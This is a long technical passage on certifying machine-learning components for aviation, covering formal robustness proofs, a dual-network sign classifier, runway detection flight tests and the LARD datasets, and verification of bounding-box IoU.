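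Elboher and colleagues find this pattern somewhat reassuring. Engineers can reduce sensor noise with filtering and a good knowledge of the camera, but they can't control the weather or the time of day. The noise counterexamples are also worst cases that random sensor noise would hardly ever produce. But in real use, noise and changing light occur together. With a brightness shift of up to 0.4 alone, 988 images have a proof, but only 69 do when noise of 0.05 is added.

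The team could not combine noise with contrast in the same way. Contrast multiplies each pixel value by an unknown factor, and noise makes the pixel value unknown too, so the formula contains a product of two unknowns. Verifiers like Marabou typically accept only linear operations.

### How one answer settles several queries

For each image, the team wanted answers at 29 combinations of noise and brightness and at nine levels of contrast. Many of these answers follow from others, a property called monotonicity. The set of images with contrast changes of up to 0.5 includes every image with a change of up to 0.3, so a proof of robustness at 0.5 also covers 0.3 and all the other smaller levels. A counterexample at 0.5 also belongs to every larger set, so robustness fails at all the larger levels too.

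The contrast search began at 0.5, the middle level. There, Marabou returned 839 proofs, which also settled levels 0.1 to 0.4 for those images, and 306 counterexamples, which also settled 0.6 to 0.9 for the rest. The search then moved to 0.7 after a proof or 0.2 after a counterexample. Marabou ran 3,915 queries, an average of three or four per image instead of nine. The remaining 62 per cent of the answers followed from results at other levels.

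Noise and brightness together need a grid. Let brightness increase to the right and noise increase upwards, and start in the top left corner, with the most noise and the least brightness change. After a proof, the search moves one column to the right. After a counterexample, it moves down a row. The team's own example has five brightness levels and four noise levels:

1. At brightness 0.1 and noise 0.4, the verifier finds a proof. The three lower noise levels in that column are therefore safe as well.
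2. At brightness 0.2 and noise 0.4, it finds another proof, which settles that column too.
3. At brightness 0.3 and noise 0.4, it finds a counterexample, so brightness 0.4 and 0.5 also fail at that noise level.

Three queries have settled 11 of the 20 cells, and the search continues from brightness 0.3 and noise 0.3. Each query settles a row or a column, so the number of queries grows with the number of rows plus columns, rather than rows times columns as it would if every cell were checked. Timeouts make this reduction somewhat smaller, because each one settles only its own cell. Across the real grids, Marabou ran 13,231 queries and the team deduced the other 59 per cent of the answers.

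The saving in hours is probably smaller, because the queries that a proof makes unnecessary tend to be the quicker ones. Proofs took about half an hour on average at noise 0.1, compared with five minutes at 0.05.

### A sign reader with two networks

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, describe a hypothetical system that finds airport signs in a camera image. The system sorts them into mandatory signs (red) and information signs (yellow), then passes a crop of each to ordinary text-recognition software. If the system only reads signs aloud to the pilot, a failure is classified as Minor and level D is enough.

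In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) give the system a more critical job. It warns the crew or brakes automatically when the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without the controller's approval. They assign this version level C and leave a fully autonomous version, at level A or B, for later work.

They analysed 23 objectives added in moving from D to C. They met 14 directly, largely through peer reviews and tests of the trained networks. For four more, which concern tests of the executable code, they tested the network models instead of code running on aircraft hardware. Most of the remaining five concern tracing design details to requirements and measuring test coverage, which cannot be done with a file of weights. They rely on the system's architecture to justify these.

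The architecture has two networks, each developed only to level D, and a monitor that compares their outputs. *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) had already proposed this kind of arrangement. Level D leaves more room for undetected errors in each network, but an error in one should show up as a disagreement with the other. That works only if the two rarely make the same mistake, so the team made them as different as they could. One is YOLOv2, which finds objects in a single pass. They wrote it in MATLAB and trained it on images from the FlightGear simulator. The other is Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. A different developer built it in Python and trained it on images from another simulator, X-Plane.

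The monitor forwards YOLOv2's output if both networks report the same class of sign and their boxes have an IoU of at least 0.32. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. The team chose 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time. This threshold is loose, since two boxes of equal size meet it even when one is shifted sideways by half its width, which gives an IoU of 0.33. The team does not report how many wrong outputs the monitor catches at this setting.

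### When both networks fail on the same image

Suppose each network fails on 1 per cent of images. If the failures are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of images, or one in 10,000. If the networks share half their failures, both fail on 0.5 per cent of images, or one in 200. That is 50 times the rate for independent failures, and only a twofold improvement on a single network.

| Share of each network's failures that the other shares | Both fail | Exactly one fails |
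|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 in 10,000 | 1.98% |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1% |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | never |

The last column is a problem for the level C argument. A disagreement usually means that one network has failed, so the more failures the two networks share, the less often they disagree and the higher the system's availability. Availability above 95 per cent is therefore no evidence that the networks are independent, since it would be highest for two identical networks.

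A joint failure is harmful only if the monitor doesn't catch it. The monitor can catch one when the two networks make different errors, but here they have few ways to do so. There are only two classes of sign, so if both networks misclassify a sign, they must choose the same wrong class. If both miss a holding-position sign, the monitor has no boxes to compare, and the scene looks like a taxiway without a sign.

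Using different code and training images does not make two networks' failures independent, because some images are hard for both. If one image in 20 is foggy, and each network fails on a fifth of the foggy images and on no others, each fails on 1 per cent of all images. Even if their failures on foggy images are independent, both fail on 4 per cent of those images, or one in 500 of all images. That is 20 times the rate expected if their failures were independent across all images.

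The team's data requirements could create shared failures too. Both datasets follow the same list of three American airports, four kinds of weather and four times of day. The list leaves out night, so neither network's dataset has to include signs at night. In the ANAC-EASA-FAA-TCCA Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, experts from the Brazilian, European, US and Canadian authorities describe how such mistakes, including mistakes in requirements, stay in a certified design until particular conditions expose them. Their report covers only catastrophic failures on large aircraft, but the mechanism does not depend on severity.

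The team could address this by measuring how often both networks fail together. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls it "clearly a challenge" to build dissimilar learned components and estimate how well they avoid common faults. To support a joint failure rate of one in 10,000 by testing, the team would need about 30,000 independent images without a joint failure. Its published data inventory lists 552 images, 48 of them with snow.

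It is hard to say what rate would be good enough. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) gives a target of 10⁻⁴ failures per approach for a runway detector at level C. A rate per image does not convert directly to a rate per approach, or per taxi past a sign, because each involves many images. A single bad frame may do no harm, but fog or a dirty lens can spoil every frame in a sequence.

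EASA does not allow lower levels for items inside a machine-learning component, so the argument would also require an authority to treat the two networks as separate components.

### Safety nets

A safety net avoids the question of independence because its fallback is right wherever the network is known to be wrong. In Christensen and colleagues' collision-avoidance design, the fallback is a table of the grid points where the network gave the wrong advice. A real encounter rarely matches a grid point exactly, so the software first rounds it to the nearest one.

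Their horizontal system uses 40 small networks with 53,792 grid points each, and the vertical one uses nine networks with about four million each. On average, the networks gave the right advice on 99.65 per cent of the horizontal points and 97.77 per cent of the vertical ones. A worse network would need a bigger backup table, but the combined advice would still be correct at every grid point. The team trains and tests on the same data because there are no unseen grid points, and they want the networks to memorise the answers.

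The method needs a grid small enough to check completely and a known correct answer at every point. Christensen and colleagues claim the guarantee only "whenever the input space can be meaningfully discretized", and they tested it on networks with three or four numerical inputs. They report no results for images. Even for collision avoidance, they estimate that covering the full operating range of the horizontal system would take about 1.2 billion points per network instead of 53,792.

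There are far too many possible images to check one by one. Even if every pixel of a 32-by-32 Airbus crop could only be black or white, there would be about 10^308 possible images, and nobody has a list of the right answers for them.

A smaller table would not help much. Airbus could store the 197 test images that its classifier got wrong, but a new camera frame would almost never match one of them exactly. If the software also accepted near matches, someone would have to choose a similarity threshold, and the guarantee would be lost. If the grid were instead built from the type of object, its distance and the weather, the software could not look up an entry without first identifying the object, which is the classifier's task.

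### What each approach leaves unproved

The Airbus proofs use images already cropped and centered on the object, so they do not cover the software that finds the object in the full picture. They also count misclassifying an aircraft as a vehicle the same as misclassifying a person as empty tarmac. A proof that a person is never classified as "no object" would address the hazard more directly, and it would probably succeed on more images because it has fewer outcomes to rule out.

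Even the good brightness results are less realistic than they look, because the perturbation set adds the same amount to every pixel and can turn a value of 0.8 into 1.3. A real camera caps values at 1 and loses the detail in bright areas. Many overexposed images therefore lie outside the set, however large the brightness limit.

The largest gap for the sign reader is the rate of joint failures, but the text on the signs is also a gap. The monitor compares only classes and boxes, so two networks can agree on a red sign while the text-recognition software misreads the runway number. A box half a sign's width out of place would pass the monitor and could cut off half the text. The evidence for agreement also comes from simulated images, though the earlier level D study included about 50 real frames, mostly from public cockpit videos.

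A safety net's guarantee covers only the grid points. At the far end of the horizontal grid, neighbouring points are 8,000 feet apart, and rounding to the nearest one may select advice that does not suit the aircraft's actual position. The guarantee also depends on the original table being correct. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier safety net that used formal verification to cover the space between points. Its developers divided a reduced version of the problem, with fixed speeds, into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check the network's advice throughout each box. Where they could not confirm the advice, they stored the table's advice instead.

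## Runway detection as a test task: a flight-tested system and the LARD datasets

A landing system has to find the runway in the full image before it can measure anything, whereas the Airbus taxiing classifier receives images that are already cropped. Daedalean tested such a landing system in flight in 2021 but did not release its networks or images, so other researchers had nothing comparable to train or verify. The public LARD datasets later provided a shared test task.

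### From a photograph to a glide-slope reading

Daedalean's camera takes six 12-megapixel photographs a second. The first network draws boxes around possible runways, and a tracker, which is ordinary software, links the boxes from one photograph to the next. It offers a runway for selection only after several detections, and drops the runway after too many photographs without a detection. Once the pilot has chosen a runway, the software triples the size of its box, resizes the image inside to 128 by 128 pixels and passes it to the second network.

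Later systems often locate the runway's four corners at this stage. Balduzzi and colleagues chose not to rely on corners, partly because the estimated height depends on the angle between the runway's two sides, so a small error in one corner can cause a large error in height. Their network estimates six numbers that describe the runway's outline: the two coordinates of the vanishing point (where the sides would meet if extended), the distance from there to the threshold, and three angles. A pose consists of three coordinates and three rotations, so at least six numbers are needed to determine it.

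A single photograph is not enough to determine scale, because a runway twice as large and twice as far away looks the same. The software therefore looks up the runway's width in a database and uses a fixed formula to convert the width and the six numbers into a pose. A Kalman filter then smooths the poses by combining each new measurement with a prediction of how the aircraft moves.

If the runway width recorded in the database is 5 per cent too small, the calculated distance and height are also 5 per cent too small, but their ratio is unchanged, so the glide-slope angle is still right. On one approach during the test flights, a slightly wrong width made the system underestimate distance and height, but the glide-slope angle stayed within 0.3 degrees of the reference.

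### Checking for unfamiliar images

The design includes two checks for images unlike those the networks were trained on. The first uses no machine learning. It confirms that the aircraft is within the operating limits, using a rough position from another instrument such as GPS, and measures image properties such as brightness, contrast and sharpness.

The second check relies on disagreement. The network that measures the runway is really four networks of the same design, each trained from a different random starting point. Each one reports its estimates and how uncertain they are. For any one of the six numbers, the combined uncertainty is

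total variance = average of the four reported variances + variance of the four estimates.

Suppose three networks estimate an angle at 2 degrees and a fourth estimates it at 4 degrees, each with an output standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. The average of the output variances is 0.25 and the variance of the estimates is 0.75, so the total is 1 and the combined standard deviation is 1 degree, twice that of any single network. The software compares such totals with their usual size on the training images and flags the photograph if they are too large.

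This component was unfinished at the time of the test flights, and the team switched it off, so the flights provide no evidence about how well it works.

### Two flights in Florida

On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 with the camera under its right wing made 18 approaches over two flights. FAA staff were invited to watch the output on board. The system was meant to guide the pilot from about 2 nautical miles (3.7 kilometres) to 0.3 nautical miles (560 metres) before the threshold. The runways included one that the team had filmed on 25 approaches for training, one filmed on only two, and two at Vero Beach that were not in the training data.

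On the first approach, the system engaged at 1.9 nautical miles and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track for most of the descent. The team measured glide-slope deviation from a point one kilometre beyond the threshold, so 0.3 degrees is about 24 metres of height at the start and 8 metres at the end. GPS was the best reference available, but the team assumed it was uncertain by 10 metres, so the comparison can't confirm that the system was accurate to 0.3 degrees near the end of the approach.

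The failures are more informative:

- During deliberately sharp turns, the system lost the runway for a few seconds. The onboard computer could run the detector only once every 1.4 seconds, and the software had to extrapolate in between.
- On two approaches to one of the Vero Beach runways, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never locked on to the right one. Its uncertainty was very high, so it gave no guidance.
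- While the aircraft was cruising between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway.
- On the second flight, the system engaged later and later as the light faded. It did not engage at all on the final landing, which was well outside its operating limits. The FAA pilots noted that they could still see the runway when the system could not detect it.

Most of these are failures to provide guidance, which the team's hazard analysis rates as Minor when a pilot is flying. The river error is more worrying because the system reported a runway where there was none. Eighteen approaches are too few to estimate a failure rate. Even with no failures, the 3/n rule would only have supported a rate below about one in six.

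### Errors on new runways

The team had more than 200,000 real images, and a trained person needed about 20 seconds to label each one, or about 1,100 hours in total. But the images came from only 14 airports, and errors were much larger on runways outside the training set. The figures below are for a partly trained version of the second network.

| Images | Median error, angle between the sides | Median error, threshold distance | Error exceeded in 5% of images, threshold distance | Threshold distances within one reported standard deviation |
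|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back images of familiar runways | 0.4° | 1.6 pixels | 18.3 pixels | 76% |
| Runways excluded from training | 1.7° | 17.3 pixels | 312.5 pixels | 27% |

If the errors follow a bell curve and the network's reported uncertainty is correct, about 68 per cent of errors should lie within one standard deviation. On the excluded runways, only 27 per cent did. The network was overconfident where it was least accurate. This weakens the second check on unfamiliar images, which uses the same reported uncertainty. The familiar-runway figures also overstate the network's performance, since a held-back image may come from a fraction of a second before or after a training image.

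Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised some features of the training runways and needed data from more runways. They also calculate statistical limits on its errors, but only to illustrate the method. The calculation assumes a test set of a million images, which nobody had collected, and leaves out one runway where the errors were clearly biased. Collecting a million images at six a second would take 46 hours of flight, and consecutive images would be too similar to count as independent.

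It is unclear whether the landing system was ever certified. Destinus (2026), a developer of civil and military flight systems, announced in January 2026 that it had completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. ASDNews' *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean* (2026) quotes Destinus's founder on plans to use the technology in interceptors, cruise missiles and drones while continuing the civil work.

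The FAA has meanwhile sponsored research on a more critical task. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) study a hypothetical level A system that uses cameras to steer the aircraft towards the centre of the runway after touchdown. They build a structured safety argument in which developers must show that they specified the right behaviour, that the system implements it, and that anything else the system does is harmless.

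### The first LARD collection

Ducoffe and colleagues released LARD, short for Landing Approach Runway Detection, in 2023. Most of its images come from Google Earth Studio, which renders views of the ground from satellite imagery. A person marks the corners of each runway once, as geographic coordinates, and software calculates where they appear from any camera position. In a simple camera model, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead lies

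f · X / Z

pixels from the centre of the image, where f depends on the camera's resolution and field of view. One annotation is therefore enough for any number of images.

The training set has 14,433 images of 32 runways at 16 airports. The test set has 2,221 synthetic images of 79 runways at 40 other airports, to measure how well a detector works on new runways. It also has 103 frames from real landing videos, to measure how well a detector trained on synthetic images works on real ones. Even if a detector made no errors on 103 independent images, the 3/n rule would only support an error rate below about 3 per cent.

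The main task is to detect one fully visible runway in clear daylight. The runway must have the row of painted stripes at its start that pilots call the piano. Google does not disclose how its software combines and adjusts satellite images, so a network may learn features of the rendering that real runways do not have. Later studies nevertheless used LARD images for proofs about runway boxes and for conformal prediction, largely because LARD was the first open collection of images showing runways from the front.

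### The conditions in LARD 2.0

The first LARD collection did not cover airports with two or more runways, which handle about 80 per cent of commercial air traffic. Bougacha and colleagues added these airports in LARD 2.0 and redefined the operational design domain (ODD). The aircraft must be between 280 and 6,000 metres from the runway threshold and within 3 degrees of the centreline. Its vertical angle, measured from a point 305 metres beyond the threshold, must be between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees. This allows heights of about 200 to 570 metres at the farthest distance and about 18 to 53 metres at the nearest.

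The aircraft's nose may point between 15 degrees below the horizon and 5 degrees above it. The limits on yaw (how far the nose points left or right of the runway's direction) and roll (how far the wings tilt) depend on distance.

| Distance before the threshold | Yaw | Roll |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 to 4,500 m | up to 24° either way | up to 30° either way |
| 4,500 to 2,500 m | up to 24° either way | up to 15° either way |
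| 2,500 to 280 m | up to 18.5° either way | up to 10° either way |

The lateral angle, previously 4 degrees, and the near end are tighter than in 2023, but most of the other ranges are wider. The vertical angle, for example, previously ran from 2.2 to 3.8 degrees. The new paper still describes the cone as tighter than before.

The team started with the world's 300 busiest airports and kept the 260 with good enough satellite images, with about 980 runways in total. For each runway, they drew ten random poses in each of the three distance segments. They rendered the same poses with three virtual globes (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator). This would have produced almost 150,000 images, but they discarded those with faults such as missing markings or a camera inside a hillside, leaving about 110,000. Half of the airports are for training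 and half for testing, so no runway appears in both sets.

Combining five sources created a labelling problem, because each one places the same runway in a slightly different position. The images span 60 degrees over 1,024 pixels, so the focal length f is about 887 pixels. A 3-metre error in a corner's position moves it by less than half a pixel in an image taken from 6,000 metres away, but by nearly 10 pixels from 280 metres. To correct the positions, the team pointed a virtual camera straight down at every threshold in every source. They trained a detector on 500 hand-labelled images to find the painted stripes, and calculated the corners from its output. People screened the overhead images beforehand, but the ground-truth positions in LARD 2.0 still depend partly on this neural network, so any systematic error in it would carry over into the labels.

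### When several runways are in view

At a large airport, camera images often include runways that the aircraft isn't approaching. The LARD 2.0 software labels each runway in view separately. It labels a runway "In ODD" if the aircraft is inside that runway's approach cone, and "Extended ODD" if some value is outside the normal range but no more than twice the limit. It treats any other runway as outside the task.

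Suppose an aircraft is flying straight towards one of two parallel runways 300 metres apart, with their thresholds level. At 6,000 metres, the second runway is 2.9 degrees to the side and counts as In ODD. At about 5,700 metres, the angle passes 3 degrees and the label changes to Extended ODD. At about 2,850 metres, it passes 6 degrees and the second runway falls outside both categories. The detector is therefore supposed to stop reporting a runway as it becomes easier to see. A network trained to do this has to judge geometry as well as recognise runways, and near the limits a fraction of a degree may change the label.

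This affects the scoring. The usual measure for detectors is average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1. A predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with a true box reaches a chosen threshold, and each true box can be matched only once. The measure ranks the boxes by the detector's confidence. Suppose there are two In ODD runways and the detector reports three boxes, of which the first and third in the ranking are correct. One of one box is correct by the first correct box, and two of three by the second, so the average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. Mean average precision (mAP) usually averages this over object classes, but here there is only one class.

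The second box might be a good match for an Extended ODD runway, and it seems harsh to count that as a false alarm. Bougacha and colleagues therefore define an extended score, e-mAP. If I is the set of In ODD runways and E the set of Extended ODD ones, then

e-mAP = the largest value of mAP(I ∪ J) over all subsets J of E.

The scorer thus includes whichever Extended ODD runways give the detector the highest score. In the example, it would add the runway that the second box matched, raising the score from 0.83 to 1. If the detector had missed that runway, the scorer would leave it out, so the miss would not lower the score. By this definition, the e-mAP should never be lower than the ordinary score on In ODD runways.

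### How well the detectors score

The team trained two versions of YOLOv8, a widely used detector: one to find only In ODD runways, and the other to find Extended ODD runways too. The last column gives the score averaged over a range of IoU thresholds, conventionally 0.5 to 0.95.

| Runways used in training | Runways used in scoring | Score at IoU 0.5 | Averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In ODD | In ODD | 0.967 | 0.697 |
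| In ODD | In ODD and Extended | 0.908 | 0.650 |
| In ODD | e-mAP | 0.965 | 0.688 |
| In ODD and Extended | In ODD | 0.870 | 0.627 |
| In ODD and Extended | In ODD and Extended | 0.967 | 0.694 |
| In ODD and Extended | e-mAP | 0.969 | 0.698 |

The drop from 0.97 to 0.70 in the first row means the detector usually finds the runway but often draws the box imprecisely. Small runways probably account for much of this. Shifting a 7-pixel-wide runway box sideways by one pixel lowers the IoU to 0.75, and shifting it by two lowers it to 0.56. For a box 140 pixels wide, a one-pixel shift leaves an IoU of 0.99. The paper does not break the results down by distance, although the team plans to.

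For the first stage of a landing system, the score at IoU 0.5 is probably more relevant, because a crop with a wide margin can still contain the whole runway when the box is inaccurate. Neither score is the probability that the detector finds the runway. The first detector reported 80,002 boxes, but the test images contain only 61,788 labelled runways, so at least 18,000 boxes matched none of them. Some of these boxes may show real runways outside both bands. Average precision can still be high if most of the unmatched boxes have low confidence, but a landing system needs a confidence threshold for acting on a box, and the number of false alarms above that threshold matters more than how the boxes are ranked.

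The first detector's e-mAP is slightly lower than its ordinary score on In ODD runways, which should be impossible under the definition of e-mAP. The runway counts in the paper suggest that this happened because the team included every Extended ODD runway the detector found, instead of choosing the subset with the best score.

The two detectors have almost equal e-mAP scores, but the first found about 57 per cent of the Extended ODD runways and the second about 95 per cent. The score also does not penalise a detector for reporting a neighbouring runway, which is reasonable in a test of detection alone. In the Vero Beach flights, however, a parallel runway prevented the system from locking on to the correct one.

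### Moving between simulators

To see how much the image source matters, Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven detectors of a newer type, YOLOv11. They trained five on one source each, five on all sources but one, and one on all sources. They then tested each detector on images from every source.

The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others. The team attributes this to the simulator's own 3D runway models and textures. Detectors trained on ArcGIS and Bing Maps did reasonably well on each other's images, since both sources lay flat satellite pictures over the terrain. Google Earth, which combines satellite pictures with 3D buildings, was the best single source. Training on all five sources gave the best average result.

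That last advantage may not be entirely due to variety, because the combined training set also had several times as many images. The X-Plane failure is harder to explain by the number of images alone, since that detector did well on images from its own source. The failure also raises doubts about results from a single simulator. Two other public runway collections rely wholly or mainly on X-Plane, and one network in the two-network airport sign reader was trained on it.

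The detectors trained on four sources did nearly as well on the missing fifth as the detector trained on all five. This is encouraging because a real aircraft camera would also be a source missing from the training data. But all five sources are computer-generated, and the experiments include no real photographs.

### Weather, darkness and the choice of poses

LARD 2.0 is still limited to good weather and daylight, mainly because the virtual globes can't render clouds and are poor at night scenes. The two flight simulators can render both, and the team plans to use them for harder test sets. Until then, a high score doesn't measure performance in fog, rain or the fading light in which Daedalean's system stopped finding the runway.

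The team drew each pose value uniformly from its allowed range, so the poses also differ from those of typical landings. In the farthest segment, about half have the wings tilted by more than 15 degrees, which is unusual for an airliner lined up with the runway. Uniform sampling is a good way to find weaknesses near the edges of the ODD, but the average score does not estimate performance in service, where most approaches are close to the centre of the cone. In Daedalean's flight data, most approaches have small lateral angles and glide slopes of 3.5 to 4.5 degrees.

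The images are also separate snapshots, so they cannot be used to tell whether a detector misses the runway for a single frame or for ten seconds, which makes a large difference for a tracker. Because every pose is on an approach to a runway, the collection does not test for false alarms over open country.

### From operating conditions to requirements for images

A dataset's gaps are easier to find if the developers have written down what it should contain. Bougacha and colleagues describe a process by Cappi and colleagues for doing this, with LARD as the worked example. Developers translate the limits on the system into requirements for individual images, then check whether the dataset meets them. For example, "works from 6,000 metres" could become a requirement for enough images in which the runway is only 7 pixels wide. Developers can check this directly by counting images, unlike a requirement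 that the dataset be "representative".

Daedalean carried out a simple check of this kind by dividing the range of each of three position values into ten equal parts, which gives 1,000 cells, and counting how many cells contained at least one image. About 700 did. Most of the empty cells covered positions where real images would be hard to collect safely, such as a steep approach far to one side. Simulated images are most useful for these positions, if they resemble real ones closely enough.

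The number of cells grows quickly as more values are added. LARD 2.0 specifies six values for each pose, so dividing each value's range into ten parts would give a million cells. The roughly 29,400 planned poses could fill at most 3 per cent of them. Rendering a full set of poses takes 15 to 40 hours per source, so rendering one image per cell would take a feasible 500 to 1,300 hours or so per source. Adding ten weather conditions and ten times of day would multiply that time by 100.

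Such a check covers only the parameters somebody thought to list. Daedalean's list included terrain type, runway dimensions, season and sun position. Its analysis found too few images with desert backgrounds and none of runways wider than 50 metres, and the team could plan flights to collect both. But the list had no entry for objects that look like runways, so filling every cell would not have ensured that the training images included a river with two bridges.

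## Proving that the box around the runway stays in place

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA published IBP IoU, a method for checking what happens to a predicted box when an image changes slightly. It aims to prove that the IoU between the predicted box and the true one stays at or above a threshold, usually 0.5, for every image in the perturbation set. A test score on LARD images doesn't show this, however varied the images are.

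Verification compares the predicted box with the true box, not with the network's prediction on the original image, so a network that consistently draws its box around a motorway fails. Since the perturbation set includes the original image, a proof also shows that the network found the runway in that image.

The method first uses an existing verifier to compute a guaranteed interval for each of the predicted box's four edges. It then finds the lowest IoU that any box within those intervals could have. If that IoU is at least 0.5, the proof is complete.

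### Why IoU is awkward for a verifier

Verifiers handle multiplication by fixed weights exactly, and they can enclose a ReLU between straight lines. IoU is harder to bound because the edges of the overlap are maxima and minima, the overlap's area is a product of two unknowns, and the last step divides one unknown by another. IoU also rises and then falls as an edge moves past its true position, so inserting the largest or smallest value of each edge isn't enough to bound IoU.

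The simplest method is to apply interval arithmetic to each operation in turn. Subtraction follows the rule [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c], and multiplication of positive numbers follows [a, b] × [c, d] = [ac, bd].

Suppose the true box runs from 0 to 10 horizontally and from 0 to 4 vertically, so its area is 40. The verifier has bounded the predicted left edge within [−1, 1], the bottom within [−0.5, 0.5], the right within [9, 11] and the top within [3.5, 4.5].

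| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap width | min(right, 10) − max(left, 0) = [9, 10] − [0, 1] | [8, 10] |
| Overlap height | min(top, 4) − max(bottom, 0) = [3.5, 4] − [0, 0.5] | [3, 4] |
| Overlap area | [8, 10] × [3, 4] | [24, 40] |
| Predicted area | [8, 12] × [3, 5] | [24, 60] |
| Union | predicted area + 40 − overlap area | [24, 76] |

Dividing the smallest overlap by the largest union gives the naive lower bound:

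IoU ≥ 24 / (40 + 60 − 24) = 24/76 ≈ 0.32.

This bound is valid, but no box attains it, because an overlap of 24 requires the smallest possible box and a predicted area of 60 requires the largest. The naive upper bound is 40/24, or about 1.67, although an IoU can never exceed 1.

The smallest possible box lies inside the true one, so its IoU is 24/40 = 0.60, which is the exact minimum. With a threshold of 0.5, the exact calculation certifies the box but the naive one does not.

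### Why checking the corners is enough

Infinitely many boxes fit within the four intervals, but the worst one always has every edge at an end of its interval. We can see why by fixing three edges and moving only the left one.

Moving the edge outwards from its true position enlarges the predicted box without adding any overlap, so the IoU falls. Moving it inwards also lowers the IoU, because the overlap shrinks by a larger fraction than the union. If the overlap is 8 units wide, for example, moving the edge in by 1 removes an eighth of the overlap. The union loses less than an eighth, because the move removes nothing from the true box and at most an eighth of any parts of the predicted box that stick out above or below it.

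The IoU therefore has a single peak as the edge moves, so its lowest value on any interval is at one end. The same holds for the other three edges. Starting from any box, we can move each edge in turn to one end of its interval without raising the IoU, so we only need to check the 2⁴ = 16 boxes whose edges are all at interval ends. In the example, their IoUs range from 0.60 to 0.67. The largest box has an IoU of 40/60, and a box shifted up and to the right has an IoU of 31.5/48.5.

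The highest IoU is usually not at a corner. Here it is 1, because the intervals include the true box itself.

The minimum of 0.60 is exact for the four intervals, but it may be too low for the network. The intervals allow the left edge to move right while the right edge moves left, even if no single image in the perturbation set produces both shifts.

### Results on runway images

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on 40 synthetic LARD images of one airport, at 256 by 256 pixels, using a small network with three convolutional layers. They measured certified box accuracy, the percentage of boxes whose guaranteed IoU is at least 0.5. The table gives the results when CROWN bounds the edges. The grey-level column converts pixel values to the usual 255 steps, on the assumption that they run from 0 to 1.

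| Change | Size | In grey levels | Naive IoU bound | Exact IoU bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.0004 | 0.1 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise | 0.0006 | 0.15 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| Noise | 0.0008 | 0.2 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 1 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness | 0.006 | 1.5 | 38.9% | 86.1% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 2 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | up to 2.6 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 0.02 | up to 5.1 | 32.0% | 58.8% |
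| Contrast | 0.03 | up to 7.7 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

The exact bound helps most with noise. It also costs almost nothing, because checking the corners takes negligible time next to bounding the edges.

But an exact IoU calculation can't make up for poor edge intervals. The team also tried CROWN-IBP, which takes less computation and uses plain intervals inside the network and linear bounds only at the end. With the exact IoU bound, it certified 8.3 per cent of boxes at noise 0.0004 and none at any other setting in the table.

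The sample is small. The noise and brightness percentages are all multiples of 1/36, so 97.2 per cent probably means 35 boxes out of 36, and the difference between 97.2 and 94.4 is one box. The contrast percentages can't come from 40 boxes or fewer but fit 97 boxes, so they seem to come from a different set of images.

The noise levels are a bigger concern. If the assumed pixel scale is right, all of them are below one grey level. An eight-bit camera records only whole grey levels, so the original is the only image in each perturbation set that the camera could have recorded. Resizing a photograph can produce values in between, which makes the proof slightly more useful, but the variation it covers is still far smaller than ordinary sensor noise.

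A box without a certificate may still be stable, because Cohen and colleagues compute the bounds once and do not tighten them by splitting the problem, as branch and bound would.

The same ambiguity affects their finding about distance. Along one simulated approach, with a brightness change of only 0.002, the guaranteed IoU was lowest when the aircraft was far away, and fell to 0.34 in one image. The authors treat this as a design flaw in their toy network.

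Small boxes tolerate less movement of their edges. For a square box whose four edges can move independently, the IoU is guaranteed to stay above 0.5 only if each edge moves by less than about 15 per cent of the box's width. This limit is about 20 pixels for a box 140 pixels wide and about one pixel for a box 7 pixels wide. In a 256-pixel image that spans 60 degrees, a runway 45 metres wide is less than 2 pixels across at six kilometres, so an error of a quarter of a pixel uses up most of the tolerance.

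### Is an IoU of 0.5 enough?

Taken literally, the requirement is weak. A box that covers only the far half of the runway's true box has an IoU of 0.5, but it leaves out the runway threshold and the two corners nearest the aircraft. A correctly centred box that is 40 per cent too wide and 40 per cent too tall has almost the same IoU, 0.51, but it contains the whole runway and does little harm.

The effect of the missing half depends on the crop. Daedalean's software triples the size of the box before cropping the image. If it triples both the width and the height around the same centre, an IoU of at least 0.5 guarantees that the crop contains the entire true box. At that IoU, the true box can extend past the predicted box by at most the predicted box's width on the left or right and its height on the top or bottom, which is how much tripling adds on each side.

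More generally, a threshold of t requires a margin of (1/t − 1) times the box's width on the left and right, and the same multiple of its height above and below. A threshold of 0.8 requires a margin of 25 per cent. A system that adds only 20 per cent on each side would need a threshold of about 0.83, so a proof at 0.5 would not be enough.

An engineer could also drop IoU and prove containment directly. After tripling, the crop starts at left − (right − left), so it includes a true left edge at 0 whenever 2 × left − right ≤ 0. This condition is linear, so an ordinary verifier can check it and the matching conditions for the other three edges without multiplying or dividing unknowns. In the worked example, 2 × left − right is at most 2 − 9 = −7, so the condition holds. Containment alone would allow oversized boxes, so the proof would need a separate size limit, but containment is closer to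 what the next stage of the landing system needs than IoU is.

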